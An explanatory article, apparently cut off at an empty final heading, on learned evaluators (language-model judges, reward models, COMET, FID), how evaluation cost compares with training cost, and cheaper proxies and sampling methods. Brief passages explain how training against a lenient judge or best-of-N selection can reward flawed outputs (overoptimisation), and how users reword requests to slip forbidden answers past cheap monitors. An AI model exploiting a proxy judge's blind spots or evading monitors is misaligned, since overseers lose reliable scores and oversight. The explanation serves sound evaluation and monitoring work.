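# Learned evaluators in training and monitoring loops: their cost, and the use of cheap proxy judges

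## What are learned evaluators, and where do they sit in a training or monitoring loop?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or a machine translation. Developers use one when no formula or answer key can do the scoring and human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Many run it repeatedly during training, or on every message a deployed system handles, and the scoring can then take more time and money than the work being scored.

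Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, built a system that has most of the relevant parts. They extracted 351,162 procedures from web pages and used them to test and train models that write how-to instructions. The model receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and writes the procedure. One goal was to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. In the web page's version, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary, waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy, and only then sells to an outsider. A model wrote five steps that included the notary, the letter and the postal receipt but left out the 30-day wait. Someone who followed them could sell to an outsider before the co-owners had a chance to buy. A useful score for this model has to reflect that omission.

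### Epochs, checkpoints and validation loss

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training repeats a cycle called a training step, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes in two passes. In the first, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the correct labels. In the second, the program works backwards through the network and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An epoch is the number of steps needed to process every training example once, so a million examples in batches of 100 make an epoch of 10,000 steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, which developers can test, release or return to.

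Loss on the training examples can keep falling while the model merely memorises them. Developers therefore hold back some examples and compute the loss on those, called the validation loss. Traditionally, they check it after every epoch and stop training when it starts to rise. Large language models see much of their data only once, and their developers instead evaluate a checkpoint every few thousand steps, as the AI vendor ZeroEntropy explains. Both routines are forms of in-loop evaluation, which developers repeat during training or deployment and whose results can change what happens next.

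Validation loss takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text. For a language model, it measures how much probability the model gives to each successive piece of an existing text, not the quality of what the model writes itself. Chang and colleagues ranked the checkpoints of five training runs of Olmo, a family of open language models, both by a learned evaluator's score for the procedures they wrote and by perplexity (a rescaled form of the loss) on the reference procedures. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings correlated at 0.967 for a model with one billion weights and at 0.233 for one with 32 billion. Each run had only nine checkpoints, so the individual figures are uncertain. Still, the loss would not have predicted how the evaluator ranked the larger model's checkpoints.

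### Why an answer key is not enough

Some outputs, such as multiple-choice answers, need no learned evaluator because comparing them with an answer key is enough. A how-to procedure has so many acceptable wordings that requiring an exact match with the reference would fail nearly all of them.

The older remedy was to count the words an output shares with a human-written reference. BLEU, long the usual score in machine translation, counts shared short word sequences. The faulty apartment procedure does rather well on that kind of count because it repeats "notarial document" and "letter with a list of contents" from the reference, while a correct procedure worded differently would score lower. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered word-overlap scores ineffective for open-ended chatbot questions and a rule-based scoring program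 extremely hard to write. They also pointed out that standard benchmarks with short, checkable answers could barely distinguish chat-tuned models from the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the chat-tuned ones.

### Four kinds of learned evaluator

A *language-model judge* is a general language model prompted to grade. Zheng and colleagues distinguished three formats: the judge compares two answers, scores one answer alone, or grades with a reference solution. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the experimenters swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it passed a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20, and giving it a reference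 solution cut that to 3. These results are for 2023 models, but people still give judges reference solutions.

The judge in the how-to project reads the goal, the resources, the reference procedure and the model's procedure, then lists every critical failure, meaning a flaw serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. A procedure passes if the list is empty, and the model's score is the share of its procedures that pass. A judge's false-pass rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts as good. When Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5 in this role, its false-pass rate was about 16%, measured against the majority view of three human annotators.

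A *learned translation metric* is narrower and usually much smaller. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes in the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference. A pretrained multilingual model turns each into a vector of numbers, and a small network combines the vectors into one predicted score. Training moves that prediction towards the scores that human raters gave. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes BLEURT, a metric of the same type that also learns by regression on human ratings.

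COMET's gain over BLEU is easier to judge as a share of correct choices. Human raters had marked one of two translations as better, and the test was whether the metric scored that one higher. On English-to-German pairs, BLEU's published correlation of 0.248 corresponds to ordering 62% of pairs correctly, and one COMET version's 0.398 corresponds to 70%. Random guessing would get 50%. Rei and colleagues trained separate versions on different human measures, including how much editing a translation needed and a weighted count of its errors. Such a metric estimates the kind of rating it was trained on, so two metrics with the same architecture may reasonably disagree.

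For images, a common choice is a *feature-based image score*. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, passes 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network already trained to classify photographs. It keeps the network's internal features and discards its classifications. The program computes the mean *m* and covariance *C* of those features, does the same for real images to get *m*ᵣ and *C*ᵣ, and takes the distance

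d² = ‖*m* − *m*ᵣ‖² + Tr(*C* + *C*ᵣ − 2(*C* *C*ᵣ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the generated images differ from real ones on average, and the second when they vary in a different way. Lower is better. FID belongs to a whole set of images, so no single picture has one, and human ratings play no part in its construction. The learned component is the feature network; the rest is a formula.

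A *reward model* assigns a single number to an answer, and developers build it to supply a training signal. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the usual design: take a language model, remove the layer that predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs one score *r*. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

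P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. Only differences count, and a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself.

A language-model judge that compares answers must take both as input at once, whereas a reward model scores each response independently, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes. This affects cost, because ten answers to one question make 45 possible pairs but need only ten separate scores.

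### Targets, proxies and chains of proxies

The target measure is the one we want to know, such as expert judgement or the verdict of an expensive judge. A proxy judge is a cheaper evaluator that stands in for it. Proxies can form chains, so the same evaluator can be a proxy for one measure and the target for another.

In the how-to project, GPT-5 is the teacher judge, the expensive judge whose verdicts are used to train a proxy. The proxy is a small model called How2Judge. GPT-5 itself stands in for human annotators, and the annotators stand in for what a user cares about, which is whether the instructions work. On 200 procedures, Chang and colleagues found that How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5%, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0%, and How2Judge agreed with the human majority on 80.5%.

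Those three figures show that How2Judge and GPT-5, its teacher, disagreed on 19 procedures. How2Judge sided with the human majority on 7 of these, and GPT-5 did on the other 12. How2Judge therefore matched the human majority on only five fewer procedures than GPT-5 did, and it inherited most of its disagreement with that majority from GPT-5. A developer who compared How2Judge only with GPT-5 would see 90.5% agreement and miss that it disagrees with the human majority more often.

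Only the link between the annotators' judgments and the procedures' usefulness in practice went unmeasured. The annotators read the procedures but did not carry them out, and the 200 examples left out tasks that require specialist knowledge. In the first pilots, annotators also disagreed considerably about what made a failure critical, until the researchers rewrote the training materials and selected annotators with a short test. The references come from the web, and some contain mistakes. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, accepted 96.6% of them as reasonable ways to reach the goal. Chang and colleagues therefore call their score "an evaluation proxy" and advise against using it in place of expert review where safety is at stake.

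Evidence that one judge is reliable doesn't establish that another is. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the early studies of GPT-4-class judges do not show that smaller models running on a user's own hardware are as reliable.

### What developers do with the score

An evaluator can be adequate for one use and dangerous for another, depending largely on optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process searches for outputs or models that score well on a measure.

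Pressure on the judge is lowest when developers only use its scores to track progress, because the model is not trained on them. Chang and colleagues scored successive Olmo checkpoints and found measurable skill in the one-billion-weight model about 5% of the way through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Formatting errors such as repeated steps soon levelled off while the judge's score kept rising, which suggests that the later gains were not just in formatting. If the judge is somewhat too lenient throughout, the scores will be too high, but the curve may still have the right shape.

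Selecting by an evaluator's score adds optimization pressure. Heusel and colleagues computed FID every 1,000 updates for one type of image generator and set the stopping point at the update where the best models' FID no longer fell. For some models, FID began to rise again with further training, so the stopping point mattered. A developer can also select among answers with best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the evaluator keeps the one it scores highest. The how-to writer could produce sixteen versions of the apartment procedure, of which the user sees one. If the judge tends to overlook missing waiting periods, a version without the 30 days can win, and each extra candidate makes it more likely that such a version will appear.

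The pressure is strongest when the evaluator supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores rather than by copying correct answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores each one, and the training program changes the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the changed model. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as an agent acting in an environment. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a language model's environment as an external evaluator, most often a reward model.

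The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI established for language models with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human comparisons, and then use the reward model to score the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers use a reward model because it reduces how often people have to give feedback, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

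The how-to project used How2Judge's verdict as a reward for 1,000 training steps, along with a format check and a reward for keeping to the reference's length. The pass rate of one small model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, rose from 30.3% to 43.5%. Each step favoured whatever the judge accepted, including what it accepted by mistake. If such training goes on long enough, it can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the target measure stalls or falls.

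Screening deployed traffic is a separate role, and its main difficulty is volume. About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to a count that Chang and colleagues cite. A hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day and the same mix would have 850,000 to check, which is like running the project's 7,000-task benchmark about 120 times daily. The operator does not train the model on these verdicts, so training puts no pressure on the evaluator, but users who want a forbidden answer may reword their requests until one gets through. How2Judge also compares each procedure with a reference, which the benchmark includes but live traffic does not.

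Operators can cut the work per message with a probe, a small model that predicts some property from another model's internal activations (the numbers that model computes while processing text). They can also build a cascade, in which a judge that needs little compute sees every case and passes some on to a judge that needs more. The scores from the probe or the first judge don't reveal which bad outputs it missed. To find those, operators also need to score a small random sample of cases, called an audit sample, with the target measure.

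## When does evaluation take longer or cost more than training?

Evaluation most easily overtakes training when the model is small and its developer tests it often. The cost of training depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. An evaluation bill can rise while both stay the same:

total cost = *E* × *P* × *S* × (*g* + *j*).

Here *E* is the number of evaluations, *P* the number of prompts in each, *S* the number of answers the model writes per prompt, *g* the cost of generating one answer and *j* the cost of judging it. The unit for *g* and *j* can be dollars or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models.

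Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the 7,000 tasks of the how-to benchmark, with one answer per task. At invented prices of 0.2 cents to generate an answer and 1 cent to judge it, the bill is $1,680. A judge that costs a tenth as much reduces the bill to $420. If the two prices were swapped, the original bill would be the same, but the same discount on the judge would save only $252, because a cheaper judge reduces only *j*. If judging makes up a share *s* of the cost per answer, a judge *k* times cheaper saves *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) of the bill, which is always less than *s*. Reducing *E*, *P* or *S*, for instance by testing on fewer prompts, lowers the cost of both generation and judging.

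Evaluation adds less cost when the answers would be generated anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers to learn from them, and a live service has to generate them for its users. The only added cost is then the evaluator's, *j*, and a judge that costs a tenth as much reduces it by 90%. Cheap judges are therefore most useful as reward models and monitors.

### Ten-minute epochs, fifteen-minute evaluations

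If a model trains for 10 minutes per epoch and then stops for a 15-minute evaluation, evaluation takes up 60% of each 25-minute cycle. Doubling the training speed shortens the cycle to 20 minutes, a saving of 20%, and even instant training would save only 40%. Doubling the evaluation speed saves 30%. Evaluating after every third epoch saves 40%, since three epochs then take 45 minutes instead of 75, but the developer has a third as many evaluated checkpoints to compare.

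How much a faster judge helps depends on how the 15 minutes are split between generation and judging. If generation takes five minutes and judging ten, a judge ten times faster shortens the cycle to 16 minutes. In *GISTBench* (2026), a language model infers users' interests from records of their activity, and judge models check the results. The split is also one to two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights. Generation takes 54 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and judging takes 108, so a judge that took no time would still leave a third of the GPU hours.

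### Small models with many checkpoints

The claim that evaluation can cost more than pretraining goes back to Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. They wrote that the costs of large benchmarks "may even surpass those of pretraining" when developers evaluate checkpoints. This was a passing remark in the introduction, with a citation but no calculation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, presents it as the result of an analysis of Pythia, a family of open language models.

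*Pythia* (2023) gives enough information to calculate when evaluation would take as many GPU-hours as training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, each on two versions of the same text collection, and saved 154 checkpoints of each of the 16 models, or 2,464 in total. The paper also gives the GPU-hours used to train a model of each size. If testing one checkpoint takes 1/154 of those hours, testing all of that model's checkpoints takes as many GPU-hours as training it.

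| Weights in the model | Training one model (A100 GPU-hours) | Break-even cost of testing one checkpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 3.3 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | 31 |
| 2.8 billion | 14,240 | 92 |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 218 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 469 |

For the smallest Pythia model, testing all 154 checkpoints takes as many GPU-hours as training did if each test takes three and a half GPU-hours. For the largest, which has 12 billion weights, the break-even is nearly 470 GPU-hours per test. HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), took 540 GPU-hours on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. It should take somewhat less on the largest Pythia model, so running it on all 154 checkpoints would take roughly as many GPU-hours as training did. On GPT-J, which has six billion weights,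 HELM took 860 GPU-hours, about four times the break-even for the Pythia model nearest to it in size. But about 90% of those hours were on RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are slower than the A100s that trained Pythia, so the real ratio is lower.

The remark is therefore true for a HELM-sized test on every checkpoint, but few developers test that much. Biderman and colleagues evaluated their models on eight common benchmarks, which is a far lighter load. Testing ten checkpoints instead of 154 also raises every break-even point in the table about fifteenfold. Evaluating the smallest model would then take more compute than training it only if each test used more than 51 GPU-hours.

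### What the published bills paid for

The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on the model being tested. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) covered 30 models, and testing those accessed through a company's paid interface cost from $85 to $10,926 per model at 2022 prices, which are now out of date. OpenAI's davinci and ada each processed about 422 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in about 600,000 queries, yet davinci cost $8,440 and ada $169. The $85 model was cheap partly because it specialised in code and received only a tenth as many queries.

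Evaluating each of the ten open models in HELM took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours, with a median of about 1,800. Perlitz and colleagues cite "4K+ GPU hours" for a single model, but only BLOOM, the largest open model in the set, took that long. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) repeats the figure and adds that it does not include monitoring during training. HELM scored most answers with answer keys and fixed formulas, so nearly all the money and time went on generating the answers, and a cheaper judge would have made almost no difference.

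Generation costs even more when the model acts as an agent, working through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or attempts at a task, averaging $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens each. Output tokens cost $75 per million for Claude Opus 4.1 but 40 cents per million for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Spending more didn't always improve scores much. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Most of these benchmarks check the outcome with a program or a known answer, so the judge is again a small part of the cost.

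*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of the same leaderboard at about $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 per run, where a run takes one agent through a whole benchmark. This total is a later count of the leaderboard's own records, made after its operators had added more runs. It agrees with the $40,000 figure because the two share most of their data, so it is not the independent reproduction that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls it.

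Those sums mostly paid for one attempt per task. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and measuring that inconsistency requires a larger *S*. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, gives each agent five attempts per task, or 445 rollouts in total. The Hugging Face article estimates that the $40,000 leaderboard would cost about $320,000 with eight attempts per task. Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a substantial set of runs on an airline customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the results because information about the test had leaked into the agent's setup.

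Judging matters more when the answers are free text. *MedHELM* (2025) tests models on medical tasks and uses a jury of several language-model judges. It estimates costs, including the jury, at $805 for GPT-4o mini to $1,806 for DeepSeek R1, and about $11,739 for one update covering nine models and 35 benchmarks. These are upper bounds because they assume every model writes the longest answer allowed. MedHELM also lists the jury's cost separately from the models' running costs. More benchmarks should do this, because without the split a developer can't tell how much a cheaper judge would save.

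Some evaluations include training. In *The Well*, Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) collected 16 datasets of physics simulations, from sound waves to supernovas, for testing networks that learn to predict how a physical system changes over time. To test a network design, they trained it from scratch on each dataset at five different learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights), for up to 12 hours per run on one H100. They then kept the run that did best on validation data. The Hugging Face article multiplies these figures to get 960 H100-hours per design, and concludes that evaluation here takes about two orders of magnitude more compute than training.

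The multiplication is right, but the conclusion depends on what counts as evaluation. Nearly all of the 960 hours are training, spread over 80 runs. Scoring uses a formula for prediction error and takes little compute. A scientist who cares about one of the datasets needs only five runs, or 60 hours. But a researcher comparing a new design with the published ones needs all 80 runs, and better judging won't reduce that number.

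The same is true of benchmarks in which agents do machine-learning research. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one pass through MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 past data-science competitions for 24 hours each, takes 1,800 GPU-hours. It reports that a run of PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, including the judge.

### The largest training runs

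All of these sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading language model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, evaluation "still looks like a rounding error". It gives no breakdown, but the $40,000 agent leaderboard, which covers nine models, comes to less than 0.1% of the cost of such a training run. Repeating it a hundred times would cost 4% to 8% as much as the training run. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, guessed that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. That is a lot for a university or a public institute, but a company that can spend $50 million to $100 million on training can afford it.

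Evaluators have to test a new capability when it is most expensive to run, because the point of testing early is to know about the capability before it becomes cheap enough for many people to use. Waiting would be cheaper, since Cottier found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark.

Models are also generating more tokens per test, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had earlier measured models' hacking skills with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When it raised the limit to 50 million, its estimate of the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of human work to about 14. Around 8% of the narrow cyber tasks in its suite were solved only when the limit was ten million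 tokens or more. One pass through 78 such tasks at the 50-million limit could use up to 3.9 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion in the entire agent leaderboard.

This makes *g* hard to cut. A developer who saves money with a low token limit gets a score that is too low, and repeating the test won't correct it. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the error also varies between models. But on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget, so a higher limit would not have raised it.

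People who test other companies' models can be limited by access, which a larger compute budget doesn't fix. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Many share a single connection with other testers, and it cuts them off once they reach a usage cap. These are the testers' own accounts, some of them anonymous, and Axios doesn't say how many testers are affected. The accounts are plausible, though, because companies grant access voluntarily and testers have little power to demand more.

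The formula leaves out any cost of building the test. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some evaluators also want outside testing during training, since a model can cause harm inside the company training it before its release. That would raise *E* for tests that already strain the testers' budgets.

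### Compute and waiting

An evaluation that takes many GPU-hours can still finish quickly if many machines share the work. Kapoor and colleagues spread their rollouts over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours without reducing the compute. *GISTBench* ran its judges on 64 GPUs. If the 108 hours of judging for one model were divided evenly among them, the judging would finish in under two hours.

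Adding machines cannot make an evaluation finish faster than its longest single task. If an agent needs six hours for one task, the evaluation takes at least six hours on any number of machines. A usage cap also limits the benefit of adding machines, because it restricts how many requests can run at once.

Slow evaluation matters most when it is blocking, meaning that training pauses until the score arrives. With asynchronous evaluation, training continues in the meantime. In the earlier example, with 10-minute epochs and a 15-minute evaluation after each, a 20-epoch run with blocking evaluation takes 500 minutes on one machine. If a second, identical machine does the evaluating, training finishes after 200 minutes and the last score arrives at minute 310. The total machine time is still 500 minutes.

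The scores now arrive late because a new checkpoint is ready every 10 minutes and the evaluating machine needs 15 minutes for each, so it falls further behind with every epoch. The score for epoch 10 arrives at minute 160, when the model has just finished epoch 16. If that score shows that the model stopped improving at epoch 10, the developer has wasted an hour of training. A second evaluating machine would deliver the score at minute 115 instead. Evaluating every other epoch would also prevent the backlog.

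A developer who only wants to study the training afterwards doesn't need to evaluate during it. The configuration that Biderman and colleagues published for Pythia sets validation to run once every 143,000 steps, which is the length of the whole run. They saved the checkpoints for later study. Testing those checkpoints can take any number of GPU-hours without delaying training, but the results come too late to change the run.

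### When the model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning complicates the choice because GPUs must generate answers for training as well as for evaluation. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system, released in September 2026, that handles this in several ways. In Miles, a group of programs called rollout engines runs the current model to produce attempts at tasks. Another program, the trainer, uses those attempts to update the weights and sends the new weights back to the engines.

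In synchronous training, the engines and the trainer take turns. The engines are idle while the trainer updates the weights, so an evaluation that fits into this gap adds almost no time or cost. The schedule also wastes time because the trainer can't start until the slowest attempt in the batch has finished, and attempts at long tasks with tools can differ in length by a factor of ten.

Fully asynchronous training removes the idle time. The engines and the trainer run on separate GPUs, the engines generate continuously, and finished attempts wait in a buffer until the trainer needs them. An evaluation on those engines may use the same number of GPU-hours as before, but it now uses time that would have gone to generating training data. A developer who switches to asynchronous training to save time can therefore find that evaluation has started to slow training down.

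How much an evaluation slows training depends on how many finished attempts are in the buffer. RadixArk tested Miles on a model with 744 billion weights, using 64 GPUs, and the median training step took 263 seconds. A 15-minute evaluation therefore takes about as long as three and a half steps. The trainer can keep working if the buffer holds enough attempts for those steps. If the engines were already slower than the trainer, the buffer is usually empty and the trainer soon has to wait. But attempts in a large buffer come from older weights, and Miles discards those that exceed a set age.

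Miles offers three modes of evaluation. In the default mode, *shared engines*, the engines that run training attempts finish those under way without starting new ones, then run the evaluation. This mode needs no extra GPUs and evaluates the weights the engines received last.

With a *dedicated fleet*, the developer reserves some GPUs for evaluation. The trainer exports a snapshot of the weights for evaluation, then continues training. The export can still pause training briefly, because every process that holds part of the model has to take part. Using a checkpoint that the system was going to save anyway avoids this pause. The reserved GPUs cost money even when idle, so this mode makes most sense when evaluations are frequent or long.

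In the *external* mode, Miles gives a separate service the location of a saved checkpoint, and the service runs the evaluation. The service can be any program that reads the files. As with a dedicated fleet, the trainer keeps running but may pause for an export. This would suit a developer whose judge runs on another company's hardware.

When evaluation runs separately from training, a score can end up attached to the wrong weights. If a result arrives several steps late, Miles records it under the step whose weights it measured and reports the delay separately. If one engine in a dedicated evaluation fleet still holds old weights, the score mixes two versions of the model, so Miles checks that every engine has loaded the expected version before evaluation begins. When an evaluation fails, training continues and Miles logs the evaluation as skipped, with the reason. This can leave gaps in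 the scores, so a developer who picks the best-scoring checkpoint should check whether a better one went unscored.

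## How far does it help to run the original evaluator on less?

The main alternative to a cheaper judge is to keep the expensive one and use it less. In the earlier example, with 20 checkpoints, 7,000 how-to tasks and invented prices, a judge that cost a tenth as much reduced the bill from $1,680 to $420. If the developer keeps the expensive judge but tests each checkpoint on 500 randomly chosen tasks, the bill is $120, since there are also fewer answers to generate. The results are less precise, but the verdicts still come from the target measure, so nobody has to check whether a new judge agrees with it.

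### Sampling error

If a share *p* of a model's outputs pass, and the developer tests *n* randomly chosen examples, the standard error of the measured pass rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model passes half the time (*p* = 0.5), its measured pass rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.5 with 10,000. The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so with 100 examples the model could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Because a hundred times as many examples make the error only ten times smaller, the first few hundred reduce it much more than the rest.

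The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. With a separate sample of 500 tasks for each measurement, the 13-point gain from training on How2Judge's verdicts would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it would be easy to detect. A one-point difference between neighbouring checkpoints could not be distinguished from sampling noise.

More examples reduce only the sampling error. A judge that passes 16% of bad procedures will do so in a sample of any size.

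### Comparing checkpoints on the same examples

Suppose an old checkpoint passes 50% of 1,000 examples and a new one passes 54% of a different 1,000. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the 4-point gain could be luck. Now suppose both take the same 1,000 examples. The new checkpoint alone passes 7% of them, the old one alone passes 3%, and on the other 90% the verdicts agree and cancel out. If *b* and *c* are the two shares on which the verdicts differ, the standard error of the difference is

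√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*),

or 1.0 point here. The gain is now four standard errors. Separate samples would need about five times as many examples to be that precise.

The benefit is largest when two checkpoints pass and fail mostly the same examples, as neighbouring checkpoints tend to. Random variation in the answers, or in the judge's verdicts on the same answer, increases *b* and *c* and so reduces the benefit.

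A developer can also skip checkpoints. If there are 20, scoring every fourth one takes five evaluations, and scoring the skipped checkpoints on either side of the best one takes at most six more. This finds the best checkpoint if the score rises and falls smoothly, but it can miss a brief peak elsewhere in the run.

### Item response theory

A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help to compare them, but random sampling is as likely to pick it as any other. We can identify such questions from the results of earlier models. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, is a way to fit a statistical model of each question, or item, to those results.

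It starts from a table of which earlier models passed which items. A program then fits three kinds of number to the table: an ability *θ* for each model, and a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* for each item. The probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3, so items with a high *a* separate models more sharply. To test a new model, the developer runs it on a few items, keeps their *a* and *b* fixed, and finds the *θ* that makes its passes and failures most probable. That *θ* gives the probability that the model would pass each item it wasn't run on. The developer averages these probabilities with the observed results to estimate the score on the whole benchmark.

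*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential use of this method on language models. It described each model by several abilities instead of one, grouped items with similar fitted values into clusters, and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. It then weighted each kept item by the size of its cluster and blended the weighted score with the prediction from item response theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, 100 items gave an average error of about 2 points, and the error stayed within 4 points for all but one of 99 test models. The paper also cut AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, from 805 examples to 100 with a similar average error.

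Most of the 140-fold reduction in MMLU questions comes from sampling and accepting a 2-point error, rather than from item selection. At a pass rate of one half, 100 random questions miss the true score by about 4 points on average, and about 400 would bring that down to 2. Choosing the items cleverly therefore reduces the number needed by roughly a factor of four.

Later methods do better with the same kind of data. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions whose results across earlier models are informative about the total score but overlap little with one another. A regression then predicts the total from the results on these questions, both individually and in pairs. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this predicted scores and rankings more accurately than the *tinyBenchmarks* method. It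 also works with continuous scores, which *tinyBenchmarks* had to convert to pass or fail. It performed poorly with very few earlier models.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) addresses that case by choosing among random subsets according to how well they match earlier models' results. Its method did best when only a few earlier models were available, and its main experiments used five. At the invented prices, running even five models on all 7,000 how-to tasks would cost $420, more than testing 20 checkpoints on 500 random tasks each. A developer with a new test set and no earlier results should probably start with a random sample.

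### Tests that adapt to the checkpoint

A fixed set of 100 items suits some stages of training better than others. Early checkpoints fail nearly all the hard items and late ones pass nearly all the easy ones, so those results give little information about ability. Under item response theory, the information an item gives about ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones and *p* is the model's chance of passing it. For a given *a*, this is largest when *p* is one half.

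*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this to build an adaptive test for checkpoints. Every checkpoint gets the same first item. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of *θ* and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that ability, so items generally get harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The score is the final estimate of *θ*. The researchers fitted the items on 102 earlier models, then used six benchmarks to test between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs.

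The noise measure is the sum of the absolute changes in score between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run. A curve that only rises has a value of about 1.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability *θ* | Adaptive items, ability *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

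Ten adaptive items gave almost as steady a curve as 500 random ones. At 50 items or more, most of the improvement came from adapting the items, not from reporting ability instead of accuracy. The 100 fixed items from *tinyBenchmarks* scored 30.5, worse than 100 random items, so a subset that estimates finished models' scores well can still track one model poorly during training.

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Hofmann and colleagues also used the score to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. Predictions from ten adaptive items were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random items and 9.1 for 500. The adaptive test also largely avoided mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. In MMLU sessions of 100 items, it included an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 for random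 selection.

The test can stop as soon as its estimate is precise enough. On one model and benchmark, it needed about 20 items at the start of training and over 80 midway, so a fixed number would have been too many for some checkpoints or too few for others.

These benchmarks use answer keys, but a judge that returns pass or fail produces the same kind of data. A slow judge is a practical drawback because the program can't choose the next item until the previous verdict arrives, so it can't split a single test across many machines. It can still test several checkpoints at once.

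### Spending more on the leaders

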